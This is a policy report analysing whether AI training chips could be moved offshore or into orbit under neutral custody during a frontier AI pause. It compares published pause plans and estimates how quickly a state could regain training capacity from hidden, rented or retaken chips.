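# Moving AI training chips offshore or into orbit under neutral custody during a frontier AI pause

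## What is breakout risk, and why do existing chips create it?

A frontier AI pause is an agreement to stop training AI systems above a set capability limit. People who propose one usually want to enforce it through hardware, because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips that only a few companies can make. Governments that signed could halt the production of new chips fairly easily. But millions of chips made before the agreement would still exist, and their owners could start using them to train a model above the limit at any time. One possible remedy is to move those chips to another country, to sea or into orbit, and hand them to a custodian that no party controls.

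Suppose a state signs a pause and keeps its data centres. The agreement forbids training above a set limit but lets companies go on running the models they already have, so the chips stay powered, cooled and networked, and paying customers cover the upkeep. Inspectors come for two years and find nothing wrong. Then a new government takes office, or the state hears that a rival is cheating, and it announces that it is leaving the agreement. It sends the inspectors home, and within weeks its engineers start a training run. Until that moment the state has broken no rule, and it has not had to buy or build anything.

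A breakout is a return to forbidden training, whether openly, as here, or in secret. A breakout owner is a state or company that breaks out with chips it owns. It relies on pre-pause chips, which are those that already exist when the pause begins. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, considers newly made chips much easier to track than those already sold and shipped. Barnett also warns that states that expect a pause might stockpile chips to keep some unmonitored capacity afterwards.

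### Training and inference

Training is how a model acquires its abilities. Software passes enormous amounts of data through a neural network and adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, a little at a time. Inference is the use of the finished model, for instance to answer a question or write a program. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) places training in a model's development phase, where it takes more computing power than any other step, and inference in the deployment phase that follows.

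A single chip cannot train a frontier model in any useful time. In July 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI, listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 arithmetic operations. One Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, would need tens of thousands of years to do that many. Engineers therefore split the work across many chips. Each chip processes its share of the data, calculates how the model's weights should change, and exchanges the result with the others before they all begin the next step together. This cycle repeats a great many times, and a slow connection leaves expensive chips idle, so developers pack the chips into one building or campus and join them with very fast links.

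Inference does not require this. Barnett estimates that training a frontier model takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while running the same model takes a single cluster of only a few. A company with many customers runs many copies, so its inference fleet can be as large as a training cluster, but the copies do not have to be synchronized with each other.

Most current AI chips can do both training and inference, because both consist mainly of multiplying large arrays of numbers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* rates chips by their speed in 8-bit arithmetic partly because companies now widely use 8-bit formats for inference and the major laboratories use them for training too. Some chips are exceptions, such as the Inferentia line, which Amazon designed for inference. For the rest, how well a cluster can train models depends mostly on the network and memory around the chips. An owner whose data centre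 served only customers might have to rewire it before a large training run, which would take time and money but no new chips. This report therefore calls a chip training-capable if it *can* be used with others to train a frontier model, whatever it is being used for at the time of an inspection.

OpenAI's recent history suggests that chips are only loosely tied to either training or inference. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), the company split its computing power about evenly in 2025 between inference and research and development, which includes training. The research and development share was higher in 2024. An agreement that permits inference and forbids training would require owners to keep their chips on inference for years.

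### Breakout time, from uranium to AI

Arms-control analysts measure this kind of danger in time. Nuclear breakout time is how long a state would need, after deciding to do so, to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. The 2015 deal with Iran, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, aimed to keep breakout time at a year or more. US officials had previously estimated it at two to three months. The deal limited how many centrifuges could enrich uranium, how pure the product could be and how much Iran could keep, and most of Iran's existing stock left the country. Other governments did not have to trust Iran's intentions, because they would have about a year to notice and respond if its leaders changed their minds.

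For AI, breakout time is how long it would take to build a dangerous system after deciding to break out of a pause. A proposal published in September 2026 would set the limit on AI far enough below the danger level that a skilled, well-funded team starting with permitted models and chips would still need two to three years to reach it. This differs from freezing AI at its present level or forbidding only what is above a level considered dangerous. Under the proposal, an AI is dangerous if it can carry on AI research without people and so build its own successors (recursive self-improvement), or if it can help someone attack people with a biological weapon.

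Two to three years is longer than the proposal strictly needs. Its author wants to be confident of one year, because human institutions react slowly, and treats the rest as a margin for error. Forecasts of AI progress are poor, so an estimated three years could turn out to be one, which would still leave time to act. With an estimate of only one year, the same error would leave four months. The author concedes that any such number is somewhat arbitrary, and the limit could change later, for example if someone published a more efficient training method.

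The same author believes that, at the current pace, developers are only one to two years from full recursive self-improvement. If that is right, a plain freeze would miss the target from the first day, because a state that kept its best models and all its chips could leave the pause and resume at the old pace. Governments would have to push the starting point back by deleting the strongest models (the proposal names OpenAI's GPT-6 as one candidate) or reducing the number of chips within each party's reach. Each measure can partly substitute for the other. A pause that permits a stronger model and a given number of chips might have the same breakout time as one that permits a weaker model and twice as many chips. This trade-off does not depend on the one-to-two-year forecast, which is a personal judgement and could easily be wrong.

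Chips are much easier to check than model weights. Barnett notes that the weights of the largest open models come to about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive, and a state that had deleted every copy might be unable to prove it. Sastry and colleagues argue for governing AI through hardware because chips are physical objects. An authority can detect large clusters of them, measure their power and keep people away from them, but it can't reliably do any of this with data, algorithms or trained models.

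The comparison with uranium is weaker than it first looks, however, mainly because nobody can calculate how quickly an AI breakout would happen. Physicists can calculate the enrichment curve for uranium, which lets inspectors turn a count of centrifuges into a number of months. AI progress can also speed itself up. Existing models already help researchers to write code, tune systems and choose experiments, so the last fifth of the way to a dangerous system may take less time than the fifth before it. The September proposal contrasts this with uranium, where the first 25 pounds do nothing to hasten the next 25. That is true of quantity, but nuclear breakout also gets faster near the end, because a plant that has enriched uranium to 20 per cent has already done about nine-tenths of the work towards weapons grade.

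Breakout also becomes easier as AI methods improve, even if the number of chips stays the same. Barnett collects estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the lowest estimate, a state that leaves after two years would need only a ninth of the computing power it would have needed at the start, assuming the pause hasn't slowed research. A stock of chips that seemed small enough to be safe when the agreement was signed may therefore become dangerous later. A lasting pause would have to restrict some research as well, which Barnett expects to be hard to enforce.

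The other weakness is that an AI pause would begin with millions of chips already installed around the world, many of them in places that no outsider has listed. Iran, by comparison, had no bomb in 2015, and its roughly 19,000 centrifuges stood at two known sites. Chips resemble centrifuges more than uranium because training does not use them up. A further complication is that the same chips also run the models that help to design the next models.

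### How many chips there are, and who owns them

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, a study of how to enforce AI agreements, give a world total of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, based on Epoch AI's ownership data. The unit is almost certainly the H100-equivalent, the computing power of one Nvidia H100, though they just write "chips". Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* converts every type of chip into that unit by dividing its peak 8-bit speed by the H100's. Epoch's previous total was also in H100-equivalents, as The Decoder reported in January 2026 in *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*.

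The 20.2 million figure measures total training power, but anyone moving the chips also needs to know how many there are. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the processors it makes for Google in the third quarter of 2026, which amounted to 2 million H100-equivalents. Older and weaker chips each count for less than one H100-equivalent.

It is also out of date, because the ownership data ran only to the end of 2025, a year in which the world's stock tripled by Epoch AI's estimate. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, puts the more recent growth of computing capacity at 2.6 times a year. At that rate the total would pass 50 million H100-equivalents around the end of 2026. This is an extrapolation from rough estimates. Epoch AI's ranges for individual chip types mostly span a factor of about two, and it does not subtract chips that owners have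 retired. Even so, at that growth rate each year of delay before a pause would more than double the computing capacity a custodian had to take in.

Ownership of AI chips is much more concentrated than their use. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent it from cloud companies. Epoch AI's central estimates of the computing power used by the five leading laboratories (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI) add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, or about 30% of the world total of 20.2 million. The rest runs advertising systems, cloud services and much else. A pause that covered only the laboratories' chips would therefore leave out most of the stock, and the duty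 to hand chips over would fall largely on companies that are not at the frontier of AI.

It would also affect states unevenly. Epoch AI estimates from customs and production records that, since 2022, about 72% of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself. China's share is smaller when counted by owner. Koopmanschap and Barten report that 1.12 million of the 20.2 million are Chinese-owned, under 6%, but Epoch AI's ownership figures leave out smuggled chips and do not record where chips are located. On either count, an equal rule would take several times as many chips from American owners as from Chinese ones.

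Some chips also have no known owner. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million to a particular company. Apart from the Chinese share, the remaining 3.36 million belong to a mixture of smaller firms and unknown owners, and they suppose that about a million would still be unaccounted for after a determined search. Epoch AI estimates that a laboratory with a million H100-equivalents could run dozens of training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, at the same time.

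The share of chips housed in large data centres is less certain. Barnett writes that the vast majority, weighted by performance, are in relatively few large data centres. That may well be true, but public research has documented only part of this concentration. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that Epoch counted more than 60 very large sites in July 2026, with a total of about 12 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 27% of deployed AI computing power. Even these figures include sites still under construction.

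Single sites have become very large. Epoch AI finds that the capacity of the largest has doubled every seven months since August 2024. In July 2026 the largest was a data centre that Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, with the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s, seven times the top of Barnett's range for training a frontier model. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has since overtaken it. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has only 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, which is still about 50,000 H100-equivalents and well within Barnett's range. An owner that handed over nearly all its chips but kept one such data centre could still train a frontier model.

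### The relocation idea

The usual proposal for reducing this risk is to gather chips into monitored data centres, generally in the countries where they already are. Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that a control regime must cover anywhere with enough capacity to violate an agreement, and they expect monitored data centres to be technically sufficient for the chips inside them. As a last resort, the operator can cut the power to every chip in the building from a single point. But their analysis does not cover what happens after someone detects a violation, and it sets aside questions of sovereignty. A state that leaves the agreement after two years does not need to evade the monitoring, because the building, the power switch and the access road are all on its territory.

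Relocation would take the pre-pause chips off that territory and put them in neutral custody, meaning that they would be held and controlled by a custodian, a body that no party to the pause can command alone. Distance keeps a breakout owner from simply sending in soldiers or engineers. It would have to cross a border, a sea or the edge of space, and then either hold the site or bring the chips home and reinstall them. Loss of control keeps the owner from using the chips where they are. Without it, distance achieves little, because chips can be operated over a network, and OpenAI already trains its models in data centres that belong to other companies. Custody without distance is fragile too, because a government can seize a building on its own soil even if another body runs it. Neither helps if the chips that an owner keeps or hides, its residual stock, are enough to train with. No published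 source appears to set out this combination of distance and neutral custody as a plan. Its parts come from published pause plans, studies of how to verify AI agreements, engineering work on orbital data centres and the record of nuclear and chemical arms control.

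## Where do published pause plans put the chips?

Two published plans describe in detail where AI chips would be kept under an international agreement. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence, drafted a treaty in November 2025. The AI Futures Project, a team of forecasters, published the other, Plan A, in July 2026. Both plans depend on the United States and China monitoring each other, and neither gives the chips to a neutral custodian. The plans differ in where the chips are, who owns them, who can shut them down and what happens to them if the agreement ends.

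### Monitored data centres at home

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a halt that might last for decades. The draft agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations, about a five-hundredth of the amount used to train Grok 4, and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Companies could keep serving customers with their existing models, so the chips would stay in use.

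The main hardware rule covers any group of chips with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s, whether the chips are in the same building or in different buildings joined by a fast network. Each government has 120 days to find every such group on its territory and gather the chips into data centres that it has declared to a joint technical body. It must also submit a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities and, where possible, serial numbers, and update it every 90 days. A broken chip counts as a working one until the technical body certifies its destruction.

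The limit of 16 comes from a calculation about training time. At half their peak speed, 16 H100s would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and about two years to perform 10^24. A set that size cost around $500,000 in 2025, so hobbyists are unlikely to exceed the limit by accident. But 625 groups of 16 would add up to 10,000 H100s, the bottom of Barnett's range for training a frontier model. The draft forbids owners to pool or network such groups, though a government that had already left the agreement could ignore that rule.

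Under the draft, "consolidation" can leave large data centres where they are, under private ownership, as long as inspectors can monitor them. Only smaller groups of chips might have to move to a bigger data centre, and their owners could keep using them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Even this could be slow. Scher and colleagues think governments could locate the large sites within days or weeks, but might then have to build more capacity to house the chips they collected elsewhere. They suggest the United States use eminent domain, the power to take private property for public use with compensation. Shipping the contents of the large data centres abroad would presumably also require compensation to be settled, for far more valuable property.

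The draft contains a procedure for moving chips between countries. A government must give 14 days' notice, the technical body must approve the transfer, and inspectors may watch it. The two governments and the technical body agree on the route, custody and receipt of the chips. A relocation scheme could borrow most of this procedure, but its purpose in the draft is to keep track of chips in transit, and the owner still controls them when they arrive.

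The government whose territory the chips are on is mainly responsible for stopping them. If a party keeps breaking the rules, the others can take what the draft calls protective actions, which may include disabling its data centres. Scher and colleagues argue that chips gathered in a few known places are easier to watch and disable, and that this should deter cheating. They concede that their methods for catching secret violations do not prevent open ones. They would respond to those with diplomacy, sanctions and, if these fail, other ways of disrupting the project.

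They consider how quickly a country could break out of the pause. A country that changed its mind might need a decade or more to rebuild if governments had decommissioned existing chips and chip factories, but it might need very little time if the chips were still in place. Their plan leaves the chips in place anyway so that people can keep the AI services they already have, and they are optimistic that strong verification and the political will to enforce the rules would be enough to prevent breakout.

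If a state quit the agreement openly, the other parties would know exactly where its chips were, but they would need a lot of political will to attack data centres on its soil. They would have only weeks to decide, and the state might be a nuclear power.

Scher and colleagues want the chips gathered mainly because current chips have weak security, so inspectors need physical access to check what the chips are doing. They consider two to five years a realistic estimate for developing good controls built into the chips. After that, monitoring might no longer require gathering the chips, so the plan could end with them spread out again.

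### New data centres within the rival's reach

Plan A is a slowdown that includes a pause. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents it as a year-by-year scenario and calls it a recommendation rather than a prediction. In this scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030, after the US and Chinese governments intervene. Companies keep training models under a ceiling that both countries raise together, until they pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human experts.

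In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, says the two countries would take joint control of the supply of new chips and track down the existing ones, of which the team expects to find 98.5%. They would then move the chips they found to licensed data centres, or "whitesites", which the other side's auditors could inspect. Plan A does in a sense relocate pre-deal chips, but it does so to allow inspection, and companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek would continue training with them.

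The foreign sites are for chips made after the deal. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project explains why these chips need special treatment in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2026. Plan A lets computing power keep growing, partly so that developers can afford safer but less efficient methods. If the deal fails, the extra hardware speeds up the race that follows. This is the problem of compute overhang, the idle or restricted computing power that would accelerate AI progress once a pause ended. Kokotajlo imagines countries that are a year away from superintelligence when they sign in 2029. By 2033 they might be only a month away, which would make the collapse of the deal more dangerous than never having made one. The team plans for the deal to fail because one member puts the chance that an international slowdown breaks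 down or badly degrades within ten years at about 50%.

Their remedy is to ensure that the new data centres do not outlast the deal. The United States would build its new ones in Mongolia, which borders China, and China would build its new ones in Canada, which borders the United States. If relations collapsed, China could move to seize the American data centres, and the American staff would destroy the chips before leaving to keep them from China. The same would happen in Canada with the roles reversed. Kokotajlo's team calls this mutually assured compute destruction. As a technical backup, each chip would stop working unless it regularly received a "continue message" from the rival country.

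Kokotajlo compares data centres in Mongolia with ones in Northern Virginia, just outside Washington. China could destroy the Virginia data centres only with missiles, which could easily start a world war. The owner would destroy the ones in Mongolia itself, ideally without any fighting.

One of Kokotajlo's co-authors argues for putting the data centres near an adversary rather than at a remote site, even though a remote site would be safer from attack. If the data centres were far from the opposing country, the two sides would be more likely to fight over them, and the owner would be more likely to win and keep the chips. Or neither side might destroy the chips, because doing so had become too expensive. In Mongolia, the United States could not hope to hold out against China, so it would have little reason to try.

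This reasoning counts against some forms of neutral custody. Rivals might have similar access to a ship in mid-ocean or a satellite, with both able to capture it or both finding it too hard to reach. Plan A needs a place where the chips will certainly be destroyed, so a site that the owner cannot defend suits it well. A custodian that intends to keep the chips intact instead needs a place where neither side can take them. Mongolia would be a poor choice for that, because American chips there would be far from the United States and exposed to China, which could gain an enormous amount of computing power if the staff failed to destroy them in time.

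### The chips that Plan A spares

Under Plan A, each side would also keep a "cold storage" stock of chips, which would survive if the deal collapsed and return that side to roughly its position before signing. Kokotajlo's team wants the stock to be small enough not to alarm anyone and divided according to the balance of power before the deal, reportedly 80% for the United States, 8% for China and 12% for everyone else.

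Even the smallest of those shares, China's 8%, would be about 1.6 million H100-equivalents at the world's total for the end of 2025, sixteen times the top of Barnett's range for training a frontier model. The team has a lower total in mind, but it would have to be sixteen times lower for China's share to fall to the top of that range, and about 160 times lower for the American share to do so. Hidden chips are a smaller worry. In *introduction for and reactions to plan a*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a defender of the plan estimates that a covert project would have about a thirtieth of the computing power that the leading laboratories had before the deal.

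This is acceptable under Plan A, which aims only to avoid making things worse than they were when the deal began. A pause meant to keep every party two or three years from a dangerous system needs a stricter standard. If a party was already one year away before the deal, a reserve that restores that position creates the breakout risk the pause is meant to prevent.

A simpler reason Plan A's siting can't be carried over unchanged is that a pause that stopped chip production would leave little or nothing to build in Mongolia or Canada. Almost all the world's computing power would be in pre-pause chips, which Plan A does not send abroad, so there would be hardly any chips abroad for the threat of mutual destruction to cover. Relocation would move the older chips abroad and so remove the fallback.

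| Plan | Where the chips are | Who owns them | Who can stop them | If the agreement ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty | Declared data centres, mostly where they already stand | Existing private owners | The home government; other parties by force or sabotage | They remain on the owner's territory |
| Plan A, chips made before the deal | Licensed data centres open to the rival's auditors | Existing companies | The home government, under pressure from the rival | Each side keeps a reserve in cold storage |
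| Plan A, chips made after the deal | Mongolia for the US, Canada for China | The building country's companies, perhaps with a share for the host | The rival, the owner and the host | Staff destroy them before the rival can seize them |
| Relocation under neutral custody | Another country, the sea or orbit | Owners might keep legal title | The custodian | The custodian keeps them from the owner |

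Losing the fallback matters most to a government that intends to comply. Suppose the United States hands over its chips and then learns that China has been training a model in secret. Under Plan A, it could take its chips out of cold storage and start racing again. With its chips in custody, it would have only its residual stock, and it would have to persuade the custodian to act or find another way to stop China. A government would therefore want much stronger evidence that nobody was hiding chips before agreeing to relocation than before agreeing to Plan A. Whether any inspection could supply that evidence is a separate problem, but it matters more the greater the share of its chips a country gives up.

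Some people would avoid the problem of new data centres by not building them. Tom Davidson, whose objections came up in the interview, suggests restricting new computing power while letting software improve, since a state that left such a deal would still need time to build more. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he would be very happy with a variant of this, although he worries that nobody can uninvent an algorithm. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader proposes a similar "Plan A*" that heavily restricts the supply of computing power, and thinks it could often gain 15 to 30 years by itself. Neither version would need new data centres in Mongolia or Canada, but existing chips would stay within their owners' reach.

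### What the hosts would want

Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Kokotajlo, doubted that Canadians would welcome a potentially hostile power's huge data centres, knowing that someone might destroy them. Kokotajlo replied that Canada is only an example. If it refuses, the negotiators can pick another country, and he expects several to be keen. Mongolia, for example, has almost no AI industry and may fear being left behind. In return for hosting the data centres, it might get the right to see what happens inside them, or own a share of them.

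Mongolia's government wants data centres. In Data Centre Magazine (2026), its minister of digital development, Nomin Chinbat, cites the country's natural cooling and its democracy and invites builders. But the government seems to want them for its own purposes. Inside Mongolia reports a memorandum of understanding with Blaize, an American-listed chip company, as part of a strategy called "Sovereign by Design", which aims to build domestic computing infrastructure and rely less on foreign technology providers. A country that hosted American chips under Plan A would rely a good deal on a foreign power and could lose its reward very quickly.

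Capacity is another difficulty. Inside Mongolia gives the country an AI readiness score of 3 out of 5 and reports a clear gap in infrastructure. Adiya's *Mongolia’s AI Data Center Ambition Needs More Than Cold Air* compares the country unfavourably with Inner Mongolia, the Chinese region across the border where Huawei has its Horinger data centre. These problems don't rule Mongolia out, since the United States would presumably pay for whatever was missing, but they suggest that the first large sites would take years to prepare. That delay is workable under Plan A, which fills the sites gradually with new chips, but not under a pause that had to house millions of existing chips in its first few months.

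Friedman makes a sharper version of the objection in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, complaining that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations when they are sovereign states. Host governments, chip-making countries and equipment suppliers would all bargain over access to technology, exemptions, security guarantees and money. Friedman also doubts that making data centres deliberately vulnerable would make relations between the great powers more stable.

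Kokotajlo's reply to Rodriguez partly answers this, since he expects the hosts to bargain and would let them. Hosts would gain leverage because they too could destroy the data centres on their soil, and he counts this as an attraction of the plan. But he would not want North Korea to have that power, and he thinks it very plausible that talks over who may destroy what will fail. Money and part-ownership also do little to answer Friedman's point about sovereignty. Plan A works because the United States could overrun a Chinese data centre in Canada. Canada would therefore have to accept that American forces might cross its border in a crisis, and Mongolia would have to accept the same from China. A host for neutral custody would have an easier promise to make, since nobody would be planning to invade it, but it would still have to be willing and able to keep both great powers out.

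Governments might also object to sending the chips away. Kokotajlo says some people told his team that Washington would never build its data centres in Mongolia. Others found the technical controls less plausible, because politicians distrust a mechanism that someone might secretly defeat. The team decided to recommend both and see which proved less unpopular.

The plan is also vague about who decides. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* calls it half a deal, with much detail on making chips visible and on the threat of mutual destruction but almost none on decision procedures. In the interview, Kokotajlo answers that destruction is a last resort and that governments would settle lesser disputes with tariffs, threats and ordinary diplomacy. Two great powers equally able to trigger the destruction might behave that way, but a neutral custodian couldn't. It would need written rules for when to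 release chips, when to switch them off and whose requests count, because its staff would have to act on those rules during a dispute between the two sides.

Both plans leave the chips with private companies, but one reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement doubts that this could last. The reader argues that governments that believe superintelligence is dangerous enough to need a treaty with China are unlikely to leave it to private firms, and that the United States could already use laws such as the Defense Production Act to take control. Relocation makes the question of ownership harder to postpone, because a company can still earn money from a data centre under inspection, but it is much less clear what it owns once a custodian holds its chips and will not return them.

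### Whether Washington and Beijing would agree

Neither plan can start without both the US and Chinese governments. Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that neither government was worried enough to stop AI development, though they think leaders who understood the danger would act. By July 2026 the AI Futures Project put the chance of Plan A, or something like it, at 5 to 20%. Kokotajlo guessed that the United States would be more reluctant than China, because it is ahead and may see no reason to stop. He thought China would probably want a deal once it concluded that it could not catch up, but that it might keep believing for years that it could.

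Kokotajlo has also come to think that the United States should regulate its own AI companies first and then invite China to match it, partly because much Chinese progress draws on American work and would slow down with it. A country could regulate its companies or register its chips alone, and could reverse either step if nobody followed. But the first country to send its chips abroad would fall behind every country that had kept its own. Relocation would therefore probably have to come late in any agreement and in matched stages, with each side handing over a batch only after seeing the other do the same.

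## When would a breakout owner be unable to regain training capacity?

If one side decides to break out after both have handed over their chips, it has five ways to regain the capacity to train a frontier model. It could retake the relocated chips, use them remotely over a network, fall back on its residual stock, or make or buy new chips. It could also manage with less computing power, thanks to better algorithms or model weights that it kept. Custody works only if all five are slow, because the owner will take whichever is quickest and can take several at once.

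### How long a training run takes

A simple formula gives the length of a training run:

T = C / (N × p × u)

C is the number of arithmetic operations the run needs, N is the number of chips, p is the peak speed of each chip, and u is the fraction of that speed that engineers achieve in practice. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, and 40% is a reasonable assumption for u in a well-run cluster. Breakout time is longer than T because the owner also has to obtain, install and power the chips.

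An owner that kept 0.5% of the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents would have 101,000 of them, enough for about 4 × 10^19 useful operations per second. At that rate, a training run the size of Grok 4's (5 × 10^26 operations) would take 143 days.

Strong models now seem to need less computation to train than Grok 4 did. In December, Anthropic's chief science officer published figures on how the company's models have improved over time (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that, by his account, most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on LessWrong, adds that this total includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes.

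Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replies that "most" leaves room for the strongest models to have taken more. Nesov guesses 3 × 10^26 operations for Claude Fable 5.0 and 1.5 × 10^27 for a larger model whose training Anthropic has put off until January 2027. Nesov is an outsider, and has already lowered an earlier guess for Anthropic's Opus models because of the company's disclosure. The table gives the training time for each of these sizes and for a much larger run of 10^28 operations. The two shares in the table match estimates, discussed below, of how many chips might stay hidden.

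| Operations | Comparable model | With 0.5% of chips (101,000) | With 1.5% of chips (303,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | Upper limit for most 2026 Claude models | 29 days | 10 days |
| 3 × 10^26 | Claude Fable 5.0 (Nesov's guess) | 86 days | 29 days |
| 5 × 10^26 | Grok 4 | 143 days | 48 days |
| 1.5 × 10^27 | Anthropic's 2027 model (Nesov's guess) | 14 months | 143 days |
| 10^28 | None known | 7.8 years | 2.6 years |

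If anything, these times are too long. H100s are about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, so training that way would take roughly half the time. And if the world's stock has passed 50 million, 0.5% of it could finish a 10^26 run in 11 days.

The same formula gives the number of chips an owner could safely keep. For a 10^26 run to take at least a year, the owner must have no more than about 7,900 chips, or 0.04% of the 20.2 million. For a run of 1.5 × 10^27, the limit rises to about 119,000 chips, or 0.6%. Negotiators would therefore need to estimate how much computation a dangerous model takes before they could decide what share of the chips must be handed over, and experts' guesses currently differ by more than the factor of 15 between these two runs.

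A pause is safe only if a breakout takes longer than the other parties need to detect it and respond. They have the whole breakout time to respond if a state leaves openly, but may lose most of it before they notice if the state cheats in secret.

The fastest single route gives only an upper limit on breakout time, because an owner can combine routes. Suppose retaken, rented, hidden and new chips would each need a year to finish a training run alone. If engineers could use all four groups together, the run would take three months. An algorithm that cut C to a third would reduce that to one month.

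### Retaking the relocated chips

An owner that recovered all the chips would be far over any plausible limit. Epoch AI has estimated that a US national project could gather 27 million H100-equivalents, which would do about 3 × 10^29 operations in 100 days. That is 200 times Nesov's guess for Anthropic's 2027 model.

However, a breakout owner wouldn't need to recover all its chips to resume training. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, finds that the largest site in December 2025 could complete more than 20 such runs a month, and expects Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to complete over 225 a month by the end of 2027. The 700,000 H100-equivalents at New Carlisle could finish a 10^26 FLOP training run in about four days. If a custodian stored that much capacity at each site, losing one site would be enough to end the pause.

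Training time therefore offers almost no protection once the owner has the chips back, so nearly all the delay has to come from recovering them. The owner must first seize the chips, and how hard that is depends on the host state's defences or, for chips in orbit, on the cost of retrieval. It must then ship them home undamaged and reinstall them. Reinstallation may be quick. xAI says it took 122 days to set up the first 100,000 chips of its Colossus data centre in Memphis, and it had to convert an old factory first. A breakout owner would still have its original data centres, with their cooling systems and grid connections, unless the agreement had required it to dismantle or repurpose them.

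A breakout owner would be unable to regain training capacity if seizing, shipping and reinstalling the chips took longer than the others needed to respond, however many chips were involved. The same would be true if the chips no longer worked when the owner got them, but then the custodian would need a reliable way to ruin them in time.

### Using the chips from a distance

A state can already train on chips that have never been on its territory. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a rough calculation from Epoch AI's ownership figures, estimates that Chinese companies could be renting between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The range is wide because cloud companies don't publish the figure, and the analysis concludes that nobody knows the true amount. But even 670,000 could finish a 10^26 FLOP training run in under five days.

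The simplest way to keep an owner from training on the relocated chips is to switch them off. Barnett describes this as a last resort because it would end the income from inference. In Barnett's version, states power down or disconnect their chips and let inspectors from rival states confirm it. If the custodian instead left the chips running for customers, it would have to tell training from inference reliably and be the only body that could load software onto the chips, assign them work or connect them to one another.

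The breakout owner could also rent chips from companies in a country that had not signed the agreement. Of the eight proposals for AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, only the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would restrict cloud access for states outside the agreement. Renting from a large enough cloud provider in such a state would defeat the purpose of relocation even if the custodian did its job perfectly.

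### The chips that stay behind

The AI Futures Project expects the two governments to find all but 1.5% of existing chips. Astral Codex Ten explains that most chips are in data centres the size of small cities, which are hard to hide, and that investigators could trace the others through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes most advanced chips.

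The team's central estimate for a secret Chinese project is lower, at about 0.5% of world computing power, with an 80% range of 0.1 to 1.4%. A reader quotes the key passage in the comments on the AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a post about further work on the plan. The estimate is of how much China could have on the deal's first day without giving the United States clear proof of a violation. It assumes that China prepares well and begins diverting chips a year before the deal, and that the United States carries out its own side competently. In the plan's scenario, the median comes to 1.5 million H100-equivalents because the deal starts in 2029, when the world would have far more chips. Later detection might reduce that amount. According to the post, members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects and are still very unsure.

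To hide half a per cent of the world's chips, China would have to conceal about 9% of the 1.12 million that Chinese companies were known to own at the end of 2025. An American project could reach the same total by hiding less than 1% of the chips in the United States. The AI Futures Project has looked less closely at American cheating, though it suspects the amounts would be similar.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000, more than six times the 101,000 chips in the example. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 of these, and the estimate adds an allowance for undetected smuggling. Many of the smuggled chips may be in ordinary Chinese data centres, where inspectors with proper access would find them, so these figures don't refute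 the 0.5% estimate. But they weaken the case for 98.5%, which relies partly on customer records, because the records for these chips are false or missing. The 101,000 chips would also fit in ten buildings of about the size at which Koopmanschap and Barten say satellites start to miss data centres.

The AI Futures Project is nevertheless not very worried about hidden chips. It calculates that a secret project with 1.5% of the world's computing power would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems. That seems hard to reconcile with the table, where the same share completes a 10^26 run in ten days.

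The two figures measure different things, though. The table gives the time for one run by a team that already knows how to do it. The AI Futures Project estimates how long it takes to get from today's models to much stronger ones, which requires a long series of experiments. Its best guess is that ten times less computing power for research makes that progress six times slower, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8. If the same rule holds for a covert project with a thirtieth of a leading laboratory's computing power, a path that takes the laboratory one year would take the project about 14 years.

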